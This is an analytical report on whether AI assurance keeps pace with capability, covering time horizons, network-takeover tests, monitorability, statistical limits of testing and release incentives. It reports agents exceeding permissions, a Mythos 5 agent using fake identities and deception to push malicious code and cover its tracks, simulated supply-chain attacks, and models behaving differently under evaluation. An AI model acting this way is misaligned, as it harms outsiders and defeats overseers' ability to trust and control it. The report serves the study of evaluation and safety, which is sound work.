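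METR uses a measure that is easier to picture, the *time horizon*. Its staff pay skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and record how long each task takes. They then give every task to an AI agent six times and fit a curve to the results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b controls how steeply success falls on longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

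METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's old estimate was a doubling every seven months, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. At the new rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the old rate.

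Even people close to the data have guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40. By March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

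Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Simulated company networks

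AISI builds simulated company networks and tests whether an AI agent can take them over without human help, a capability that could do direct harm. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, gives results for the first three of nine stages in one such network. Models were getting better at the easiest of the three but still rarely managed the other two.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's small, weakly defended network. By December two OpenAI models had also taken over AISI's most difficult network. AISI had hardened this network and had not deliberately planted a way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that both models succeeded in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

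These tests are weak evidence of how a well-defended company would fare, because AISI ran the models without their usual safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. But the models' increased capability has removed some of the evidence of safety. In March a developer could still have argued that its model was safe to release because no model had taken over even a small network in AISI's tests. Developers of the leading models can no longer make that argument.

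### Safeguards grew stronger while monitoring grew harder

AISI has also recorded one of the clearest improvements in a safeguard. It asked experts to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes and an already public method to break the earlier system, but more than seven hours and a new method to break the later one, roughly 40 times the effort.

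This is a large gain in the area that developers defend most heavily, but its implications for safeguards in general are less clear. AISI did not present the two systems as successive versions of one model, so some of the gain may reflect differences between developers rather than improvement over time. AISI found much less progress on other kinds of misuse, and hardly any for open-weight models. Its testers also eventually got past the safeguards, as they had with every system they had tried. Seven hours of expert work would deter a casual attacker, but not a well-funded group. Expert hours are also a less stable measure now, because the automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026 can do some of the work.

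Developers also report improvements in how agents behave. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when run without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The worst news about assurance concerns *monitorability*, how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and written reasoning. In May 2026 AISI warned that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode unless somebody acted. After that, each time it tested a new model before release, it tracked the properties that monitoring depends on. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster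 than AISI had expected.

"Many" does not mean all, and we cannot infer from a weaker property what share of bad behaviour a monitor would miss. But a decline here also affects other evidence, because control arguments in safety cases usually rely on a monitor, as did Anthropic's checks for cheating by its automated researchers. If monitoring becomes less dependable, a developer has to lower its confidence in every claim that depends on it, even if nothing else about the system has changed.

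### The ceiling and the floor

A model's *ceiling* is the best it can do, and its *floor* is what it does every time. Most capability scores are closer to the ceiling. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure the floor with questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

Researchers at Google wrote 136 groups of four questions. The questions in each group test the same skill with different names, wording or layout. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times, and used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure.

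Small error rates add up quickly over 16 tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra, which is right 97.8% of the time, made its mistakes completely at random, it would get all 16 right in only

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70,

or 70% of the groups. It actually managed 92.4%, because its mistakes cluster on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. This is better for safety than it sounds. Testers can find a mistake that happens every time, and users can learn to avoid it, whereas an occasional mistake may not show up until someone is relying on the answer. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and about half from questions it got right only some of the time.

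The floor is rising, and among recent models it has risen faster than the score on a single try.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |

All four models got at least one of the 16 answers right in every group, so the gap between ceiling and floor halved, or nearly halved, from one version to the next. This kind of gap is therefore closing quickly on simple questions.

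The scores do not show how often models fail at everyday requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly. They also don't show that people are more dependable. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly without a calculator, but nobody asked them to get 16 in a row. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, so a model that handles only text may have a higher floor than its overall score suggests.

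### Whether agents are becoming dependable

An agent has many more chances to go wrong than a model answering one question. According to Kelly and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on several agent benchmarks has improved faster than either consistency between runs or robustness to small changes in the task. This fits the capability-reliability gap that Kapoor and Narayanan described in 2025. Both also worked on the 2026 study, so they were testing their own idea.

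Agents also fall short on work outside benchmarks. Epoch AI gave six models some of its own real tasks, and none met the standard it sets for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores of all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some difference was likely, since METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most paid work. Naam also claims that the difference is growing, but this would be more convincing if others confirmed it with the same tasks over several generations of models.

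The curve behind the time horizon helps explain how agents can improve so fast and still disappoint. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the curve's slope, b, is 1. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, but it expects the trend to be similar. If the 50% horizon doubles and the curve keeps its shape, the failure rate on 24-minute tasks falls from 1% to about 0.5%. A user who keeps giving the agent 24-minute tasks is then safer, but one who switches to 48-minute tasks still faces a 1% failure rate, with more depending on each result.

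Low reliability protects people only from harms that require an agent to succeed consistently. A hospital needs a system that works every time, so it cares about the floor. An attacker can keep trying, so the ceiling matters more. If a model could take over a certain network in only 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994,

or more than 99%. At the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra needed for AISI's network, 100 attempts would cost $16,800. The useful work and the dangerous work can therefore arrive years apart, and slow adoption of the first is no sign that the second is also slow. Defenders can use the same arithmetic when they search their own systems for weaknesses, but they have to repair what they find before someone else finds it.

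METR's November update also casts doubt on the hope that AI will help assurance keep up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Poor judgement slows capability research too, because somebody has to choose which experiments to run, but mistakes there are easier to notice than in a safety evaluation. Wen and colleagues expected human researchers to design good tests, and models are not yet ready to take over that job.

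### Why no single number settles it

Comparing growth rates doesn't show whether the gap is widening, because the available figures measure different things. In AISI's tests up to 2025, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled about every eight months, which is an increase of about 70% in six months. The effort needed to jailbreak a leading system grew 40-fold in the same length of time. These figures make safety appear to be improving much faster, but task length is the estimated time a defender would need, whereas jailbreaking effort is the time an attacker actually spent. The increase in jailbreaking effort also depends on the starting point, since any decent safeguard will look like an enormous advance if the original was weak enough.

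If capability rises while assurance falls, the gap between them widens, even without a common unit to measure both. This seems to be happening with the oversight of agents, because agents can do more while many of the properties that make them monitorable are getting weaker. It is the best evidence that the gap is widening in any area. For biological misuse, capability and safeguards both improved, at least in some systems, so whether the gap is widening depends on how much protection each new capability requires.

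Many safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that more capable models scored higher on many of the benchmarks. A test of whether a model repeats common myths, for example, is easier for a model that knows more facts. The improvement may be real, and a patient is better off with a model that knows more medicine. But counting it as progress in assurance understates the gap, because the gain is in capability.

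Resistance to attack is one measure without this fault, because it gives information that a capability score does not. In results from a public competition to attack AI agents, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well systems resisted (R² = 0.097). AISI judged that the developer's effort on defences mattered most. The finding supports the view that assurance improves with work, and gives no reason to expect more capable models to become secure without it.

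Success against known failures is a poor guide to unknown ones. OpenAI knew what had gone wrong in July, so it could build a test for it and train its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to do better. The fall from 48% to 0% is a worthwhile improvement. But in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The two tests measure different things, so neither result cancels the other. A developer's models could pass every test it has learned to write, and it still might not know whether they are becoming safer overall, because the number of unnoticed failures may be growing faster than the number fixed.

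### Measuring the delay in months

Time could serve as the missing common unit. Independent testers would record the date when a model first passes a fixed test of a dangerous capability, and the date when they have shown that a safeguard against that danger works on the systems people actually use. The lag model in the argument for slowing down assumed that the time between the two is nine months. Measuring it for each capability would replace that assumption with data.

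A record of how long safeguards take to follow dangerous capabilities would have to include the capabilities that still have no safeguard. Suppose four dangerous capabilities appear in one year, and testers validate safeguards for three of them after 6, 9 and 12 months. The next year six appear, and testers validate safeguards for two of them after 4 and 5 months. The average delay for capabilities that received a validated safeguard has halved, from 9 months to 4.5, but the share that received one within a year has fallen from three quarters to one third. A developer could truthfully report the shorter delay, but the share is closer to what the public needs to know.

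The delay could then be compared with what AISI calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a capability and malicious people being able to use it. On cyber tasks, open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months. If a safeguard inside the closed models takes nine months to validate, people can already download a similar capability without it by the time it is validated. Defenders would then need to have strengthened the systems that attackers target, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. If the delay grew relative to the buffer, the gap would be widening in a sense that everyone could check.

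The testers would need to agree on several rules in advance, most importantly what counts as validated. A later team can reapply a standard like "the safeguard withstood 100 hours of expert attack", but not one like "the safeguard is robust". The frontier safety frameworks in SaferAI's study contained no such figures. If someone later breaks the safeguard, the timing should restart, and a new model should have to pass the same test before the old result counts for it. Developers should not choose the capabilities, since they would be tempted to pick ones they had already addressed.

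Delay measures only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. To learn about the rest, researchers could count the serious failures discovered within six months of each release that the developer's safety assessment had not mentioned. They would have to divide the count by hours of use, because people find more faults in a model they use more. They should also count failures during internal deployment, which would require access to the company's records. If the rate fell over several generations of models while agents took on longer work, that would be good evidence that developers understood their systems better, and had not just fixed the problems they already knew about.

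These measurements would also help decide between the views. If delays shortened as AI took over more of the safety research, the optimists' plan would be working. The case for slowing capability development would be stronger if delays lengthened even where developers spent heavily. Large differences between developers with similar models would suggest that effort and management matter more than the pace of the field. AISI has been testing leading systems since November 2023 and probably already has some of the necessary dates.

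## Can testing show that dangerous failures are rare enough?

Testers usually validate a safeguard by trying it many times and counting the failures. If they find none, a short calculation shows that they have still learned little about the failures people fear most.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, so that one result does not affect the next. The chance of completing n tasks without a failure is

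(1 − p)ⁿ.

Testers commonly accept a 5% risk that luck will fool them. They therefore look for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot show that.

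Showing that a system fails at most once in a million tasks on average takes 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails. An AI service that handles a billion tasks a day could meet that limit and still fail 1,000 times a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are bad recipes, but not if they are usable instructions for making a pathogen. To show that the service fails less than once a day on average, testers would need 3 billion trials without a failure.

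A developer can run chatbot trials quickly by using thousands of copies at once, but someone still has to decide whether each answer is acceptable. If a specialist took 30 seconds per answer, checking 3 million answers would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Another AI system can do the checking, but then the result depends on what that system overlooks. For agents that work for days on one task, even running the trials is slow and expensive.

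### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers ran into this limit long before modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) discusses a common requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

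The same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, it will fail about once every 10 billion hours. Testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would wait 114 years.

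Repairing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system that engineers repaired after every failure. By the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time and could be expected to run for another 289 before failing again. By the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units and could be expected to run for another 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made it less than four times as reliable. Faults that often cause failures show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause them. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run.

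In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did the calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If p is the chance of a death in any one mile, the distance a fleet must cover without a death to show that it is no worse is

n = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so this would take about 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could match the human injury rate in about two months by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury.

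These results strongly support the claim by advocates of formal guarantees that tests alone will never be enough for the most critical systems. The results also cast doubt on any safety case that claims a very low failure rate but cites only test results.

### What the formula assumes

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Tests of AI systems tend to violate both assumptions, so the real uncertainty is usually larger than 3/n.

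Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, so engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict failures in another. A general-purpose model enters a new environment with almost every customer. Suppose a model always gives dangerous advice about one uncommon drug. If questions about that drug make up one in 10 million test requests, 3 million trials will probably miss the problem. On a hospital ward where they make up one in 1,000 requests, the model will fail at a thousand times the maximum rate inferred from the tests. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* therefore recommends tests that match the system's purpose and reflect how people really use it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means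 that the model did better on a particular set of evaluations.

When failures share a cause, a test has fewer independent trials than it seems to. Testers might reach 3 million trials by writing 3,000 scenarios and having a program reword each one 1,000 times. If the model handles every version of a scenario the same way, they have only 3,000 independent trials, and the limit is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Butler and Finelli found a similar weakness in a popular remedy for software faults, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote on the output. The extreme reliability predicted for this method depends on the versions failing independently, and no feasible experiment could show that they do.

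An attacker who finds a weakness that random users trigger once in a million requests can trigger it every time. Testing the failure rate on ordinary requests therefore provides very little information about the risk of misuse, and testers do better to measure how long experts need to find such a weakness.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

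### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers rarely start a test in complete ignorance, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine earlier evidence with the results. It also shows how badly they do without such evidence. If they begin by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another s hours is

t / (t + s).

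After a year without failure, in other words, the chance of a second such year is only 50%.

Suppose instead that design reviews and some proofs have made assessors 90% confident that a system fails at most once in a million tasks. They want to show that it fails less than once in 100,000. With tests alone, they would need 300,000 clean trials. A cautious Bayesian calculation makes the least favourable assumptions that fit their prior belief. If the assessors are right, the failure rate is exactly one in a million, and if they are wrong, it is just above one in 100,000. After n clean trials, the chance that the system misses its target is

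0.1e^(−n/100,000) / [0.1e^(−n/100,000) + 0.9e^(−n/1,000,000)].

This falls to 5% after about 83,000 trials, so the earlier evidence has saved nearly three quarters of the testing. If the assessors had been only 50% confident at the start, they would have needed about 327,000 trials and saved nothing. If their target had been one in a million, no amount of failure-free testing would have raised their confidence above 90%, because in the worst case the true rate is just above the target and testing cannot distinguish the two.

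Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to road tests of self-driving cars in 2019. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but thinks doing so is unlikely to always be practical. Littlewood and Strigini had concluded that combining different kinds of evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet the most extreme requirements.

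The Bayesian approach helps supporters of safety cases most, since a good safety case can justify that initial 90%. For large neural networks, the figure is hard to justify because nobody designed their inner workings. Assessors could use the record of earlier models, but they would have to assume that the new model resembles them.

### Predicting rare failures from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed, but testers can learn more by also measuring how close it came to failing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so testers can calculate its chance of writing a particular dangerous answer even if it never writes that answer during the test.

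Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated the probability of a bad response to each query, then looked at how the highest probability rose as they included more queries. It followed a regular pattern, familiar to statisticians who study floods and other extremes. In the simplest case, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. A hypothetical example in which it halves shows how fast a risk can appear.

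| Number of queries | Chance of a bad response to the worst query | How testers know |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 9 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13.5% | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures, even though the trend predicts them soon after release. In the experiments, such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested, for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power.

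The method fixes the problem of too few trials but still works only if the test queries resemble real ones. It also assumes that the rarest failures continue the trend of the less rare ones. A hidden trigger planted by a malicious developer would break that trend, because the model might behave perfectly until the exact trigger phrase appeared. Attackers are also a problem because they don't choose their queries at random.

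This is encouraging for people who want AI to do safety research. Researchers can later check a forecast of rare failures against a larger sample, so AI agents could compete to improve the forecasting method without anyone having to trust their judgement.

### Working out the probability from the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, hopes to estimate tiny probabilities from the structure of a neural network. For example, a program might fail only if 30 coin tosses all come up heads. Testers would need about 3 billion runs without a failure to show that it fails less than once in a billion runs. Someone who can read the program can instead calculate the probability as (1/2)^30, or about 1 in 1.07 billion.

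Neural networks are much harder to read. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried two ways to estimate the probability that a small language model would choose a given word when it received random inputs of a specified kind. The models had one to four layers. For the words they studied, the probability was between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

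One approach was *importance sampling*, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. With the coins, a tester could use ones that land on heads 90% of the time, so that all 30 come up heads in about 4.2% of runs. Each of those runs is weighted by (0.5/0.9)³⁰, or about 2.2 in 100 million, and multiplying the two figures gives the right answer of roughly one in a billion. For a language model, the researchers searched for inputs that made the chosen word more likely.

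In the other approach, the researchers ran the model on ordinary inputs, fitted a simple probability distribution to the numbers inside it, and calculated how often that distribution would lead to the word. This did not require an input that produced the word. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

ARC is still more interested in methods that use a network's structure, because importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find an input that causes the failure. For instance, an AI system might misbehave only when it sees evidence that its overseers have lost control, and testers may be unable to fake that evidence convincingly. In 2025 ARC set a goal of matching the accuracy of random sampling, with the same amount of computation, by analysing a network's structure.

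If this worked for large models, it would give advocates of formal guarantees something between a test and a proof, an estimate derived from the model's mechanism but without certainty that it was right. So far the research has produced results on toy problems. The method also requires a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody has one for everything that people might ask an assistant. The estimate would depend on that description, much as a proof depends on its world model.

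### What Waymo learned on the road

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has done much of the driving that Kalra and Paddock thought would take so long. By the end of September 2025, its cars had covered 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

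That is good evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died, 127 million miles would show only that the death rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, a limit more than twice the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Concluding that the cars also kill fewer people requires assuming that fewer serious injuries mean fewer deaths, which is plausible because similar crashes cause both.

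A good average can also hide a recurring fault. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses about 20 times, some of them after the company had changed its software to prevent it. A child could have been hurt each time, but these incidents barely affected the injury statistics.

General-purpose AI systems can gain experience much faster than cars. A service that handles a billion tasks a day completes 3 million in under five minutes. The bottleneck is noticing failures, because a crash leaves a damaged car and usually a report to the authorities, whereas someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad. Car companies can also compare their cars with human drivers and expand one city at a time. A developer that releases a model to everyone at once learns about a widespread failure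 only after it has affected many users.

Updates also make it harder to show that failures are rare. Waymo's 127 million miles cover more than one version of its software, but each version does the same job on the same roads, and engineers can replay old situations to check whether the new software handles them at least as well. When a developer replaces a language model after a few months, the new model may take on work that the old one could not do, and the old model's record provides no evidence about failures in that work. Harms that take a year to appear may be discovered only after the model that caused them has been retired.

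Waymo's experience fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view best. They expect AI in general to become reliable through gradual deployment in limited settings, as Waymo's cars did over a period of years. Waymo's experience also gives some support to a slowdown, because a system must stay in use long enough for people to observe its failures. But gradual deployment works only if early failures are survivable, so it cannot protect against a catastrophe that happens only once.

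### When a test harms outsiders

Testers want realistic trials, but AISI found in July 2026 that these can be dangerous. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, the institute was comparing two simulated networks by having agents try to break into them, with 122 runs across seven models. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities.

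Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

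The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security team noticed the agent's traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within an hour. But AISI concluded that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

In the incident, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models did not misbehave in any of their 44 combined runs. Even if all five were equally safe, their true rate of misbehaviour could still be nearly 7%, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three. That rule also assumes independent runs, and these weren't, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

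AISI is unsure how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, but it identifies several causes of the misbehaviour that were under its own control. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its remit, although agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack), because this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. It had also accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

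During its two-month pause, the AI Security Institute tightened internet access, monitoring and test design with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and the new monitoring is meant to block forbidden actions as they happen. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had called for this kind of real-time oversight. The institute also planned extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. A follow-up by AISI (2026) says the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

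Safer tests can be less realistic. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a second language model generated the entire setting, including the results of the tested agent's actions, so nothing the agent did could affect a real person. Such a test can safely reveal that a model may attack outsiders. But the simulation may contain mistakes that a capable model detects, and attack rates in the simulation may not match those on the real internet.

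Like AISI, Anthropic paused some testing. WDEZ reports that it suspended outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks after disclosing three incidents of its own on 30 July. Anthropic blamed the incidents on a badly configured test environment run by another organisation. People who want a slowdown can fairly point out that the pause interrupted evidence about safety, and that validating a safeguard takes longer when the tests also need safeguards, while Kapoor and Narayanan can point to the maintainer who said no.

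### Common rules for evaluators

Testers in different countries could share the work of running enough trials. If ten institutes each ran 300,000 trials without a failure, their combined results could support an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate. The institutes would have to test the same version of a model under the same conditions and agree on what counts as a failure. They would also have to use different questions, because repeating one benchmark ten times adds very little evidence.

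Some of the groundwork for this exists. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government institutes from ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It completed its first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to choose a benchmark that suits the question, get a model's best performance, and keep settings and scoring comparable, as well as which logs evaluators should keep.

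Members have also published advice on harder questions. The French institute recommends first deciding which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then running a small test to see whether a larger one is worthwhile. This is sensible when testers are short of time, but a small test that finds no failures is weak evidence that dangerous failures are rare. The Canadian contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators publish enough for others to understand and trust their results. They should withhold some details, such as dangerous biological questions or successful jailbreaks, because people could misuse them and they could leak into training data and spoil later tests.

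Access to models before release still depends largely on developers' goodwill. In the United States, *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* lists voluntary testing agreements that a government centre has with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance. Common rules would help most with agents, because each trial is long and costly, and because two large tests in July 2026 showed that agents meant to work separately may find ways to work together.

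## Will developers and governments pay for assurance and wait for it?

Good tests take time and money, but a developer that pays for them gets only part of the benefit. A more capable model, by contrast, brings in customers as soon as it goes on sale, and its developer keeps the revenue. Assurance does help the developer, since a serious accident could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. But many of the people assurance protects are outsiders, such as patients whose records a criminal steals with a model's help. Economists call harm to outsiders an *externality*, and companies usually spend too little on preventing it.

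Customers could reward assurance by paying more for safer models, but they have trouble telling which models are safer. In an afternoon, a programmer can judge how well a model writes code but is unlikely to encounter a failure that happens once in a million tasks. If a developer delays a release to wait for assurance, customers may build products on a rival's model and never switch back.

### A race between two developers

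Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally good models that nobody has tested properly. Each can release its model now or spend six months on assurance first. The figures here are invented. If both release at the same time, each earns $10 billion. If one releases six months before the other, it takes $4 billion of the other's earnings. Waiting costs a developer $1 billion in testing and lost sales. Each untested release also risks an accident that would damage trust in the whole industry, at an expected cost of $3 billion to each developer.

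| | B ships now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A ships now | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 11, B gets 2 |
| A waits | A gets 2, B gets 11 | A gets 9, B gets 9 |

If B waits, A gets 11 by shipping and 9 by waiting. If B ships, A gets 4 by shipping and 2 by waiting. A gains 2 by shipping early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both ship and get 4, although both would prefer that they both wait and get 9. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if both developers fully understand the danger. Promising to wait does not solve it, since each still gains 2 by breaking the promise. Developers who face each other again with every new model may be able to keep such a promise if each can see what the other is doing, and embedded evaluators could help them see it.

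Liability can make waiting the better choice. Suppose each untested release also does an expected 5 of harm to outsiders, and courts make the developer pay for all of it. Shipping alone now earns 11 − 5 = 6, less than the 9 from waiting. If the rival ships, shipping too earns 4 − 5 = −1, less than the 2 from waiting, so both developers wait. But if victims recover only 30% of their losses because the harm is hard to trace, the developer expects to pay only 1.5 and still ships. Liability also deters too little when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns. Developers can sometimes shift liability to others by contract. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report from the UK Parliament, says developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems.

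A required audit takes effect before any harm occurs. If neither developer may release a model until an independent auditor has approved the evidence, neither can ship early, and both get $9 billion. If a developer can ignore the rule and risk a fine, the expected fine has to exceed the $2 billion gain from shipping early. With an even chance of being caught, the fine must be more than $4 billion. If the auditor approves everything, the developers have the same incentive to ship early as they had without the audit.

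The race depends on the assumed numbers. If a head start were worth less than 2, instead of 4, both developers would wait without any law. Kapoor and Narayanan's example of the self-driving car company Cruise suggests some markets work this way, at least where customers can see who caused an accident.

### What developers, donors and researchers spend their effort on

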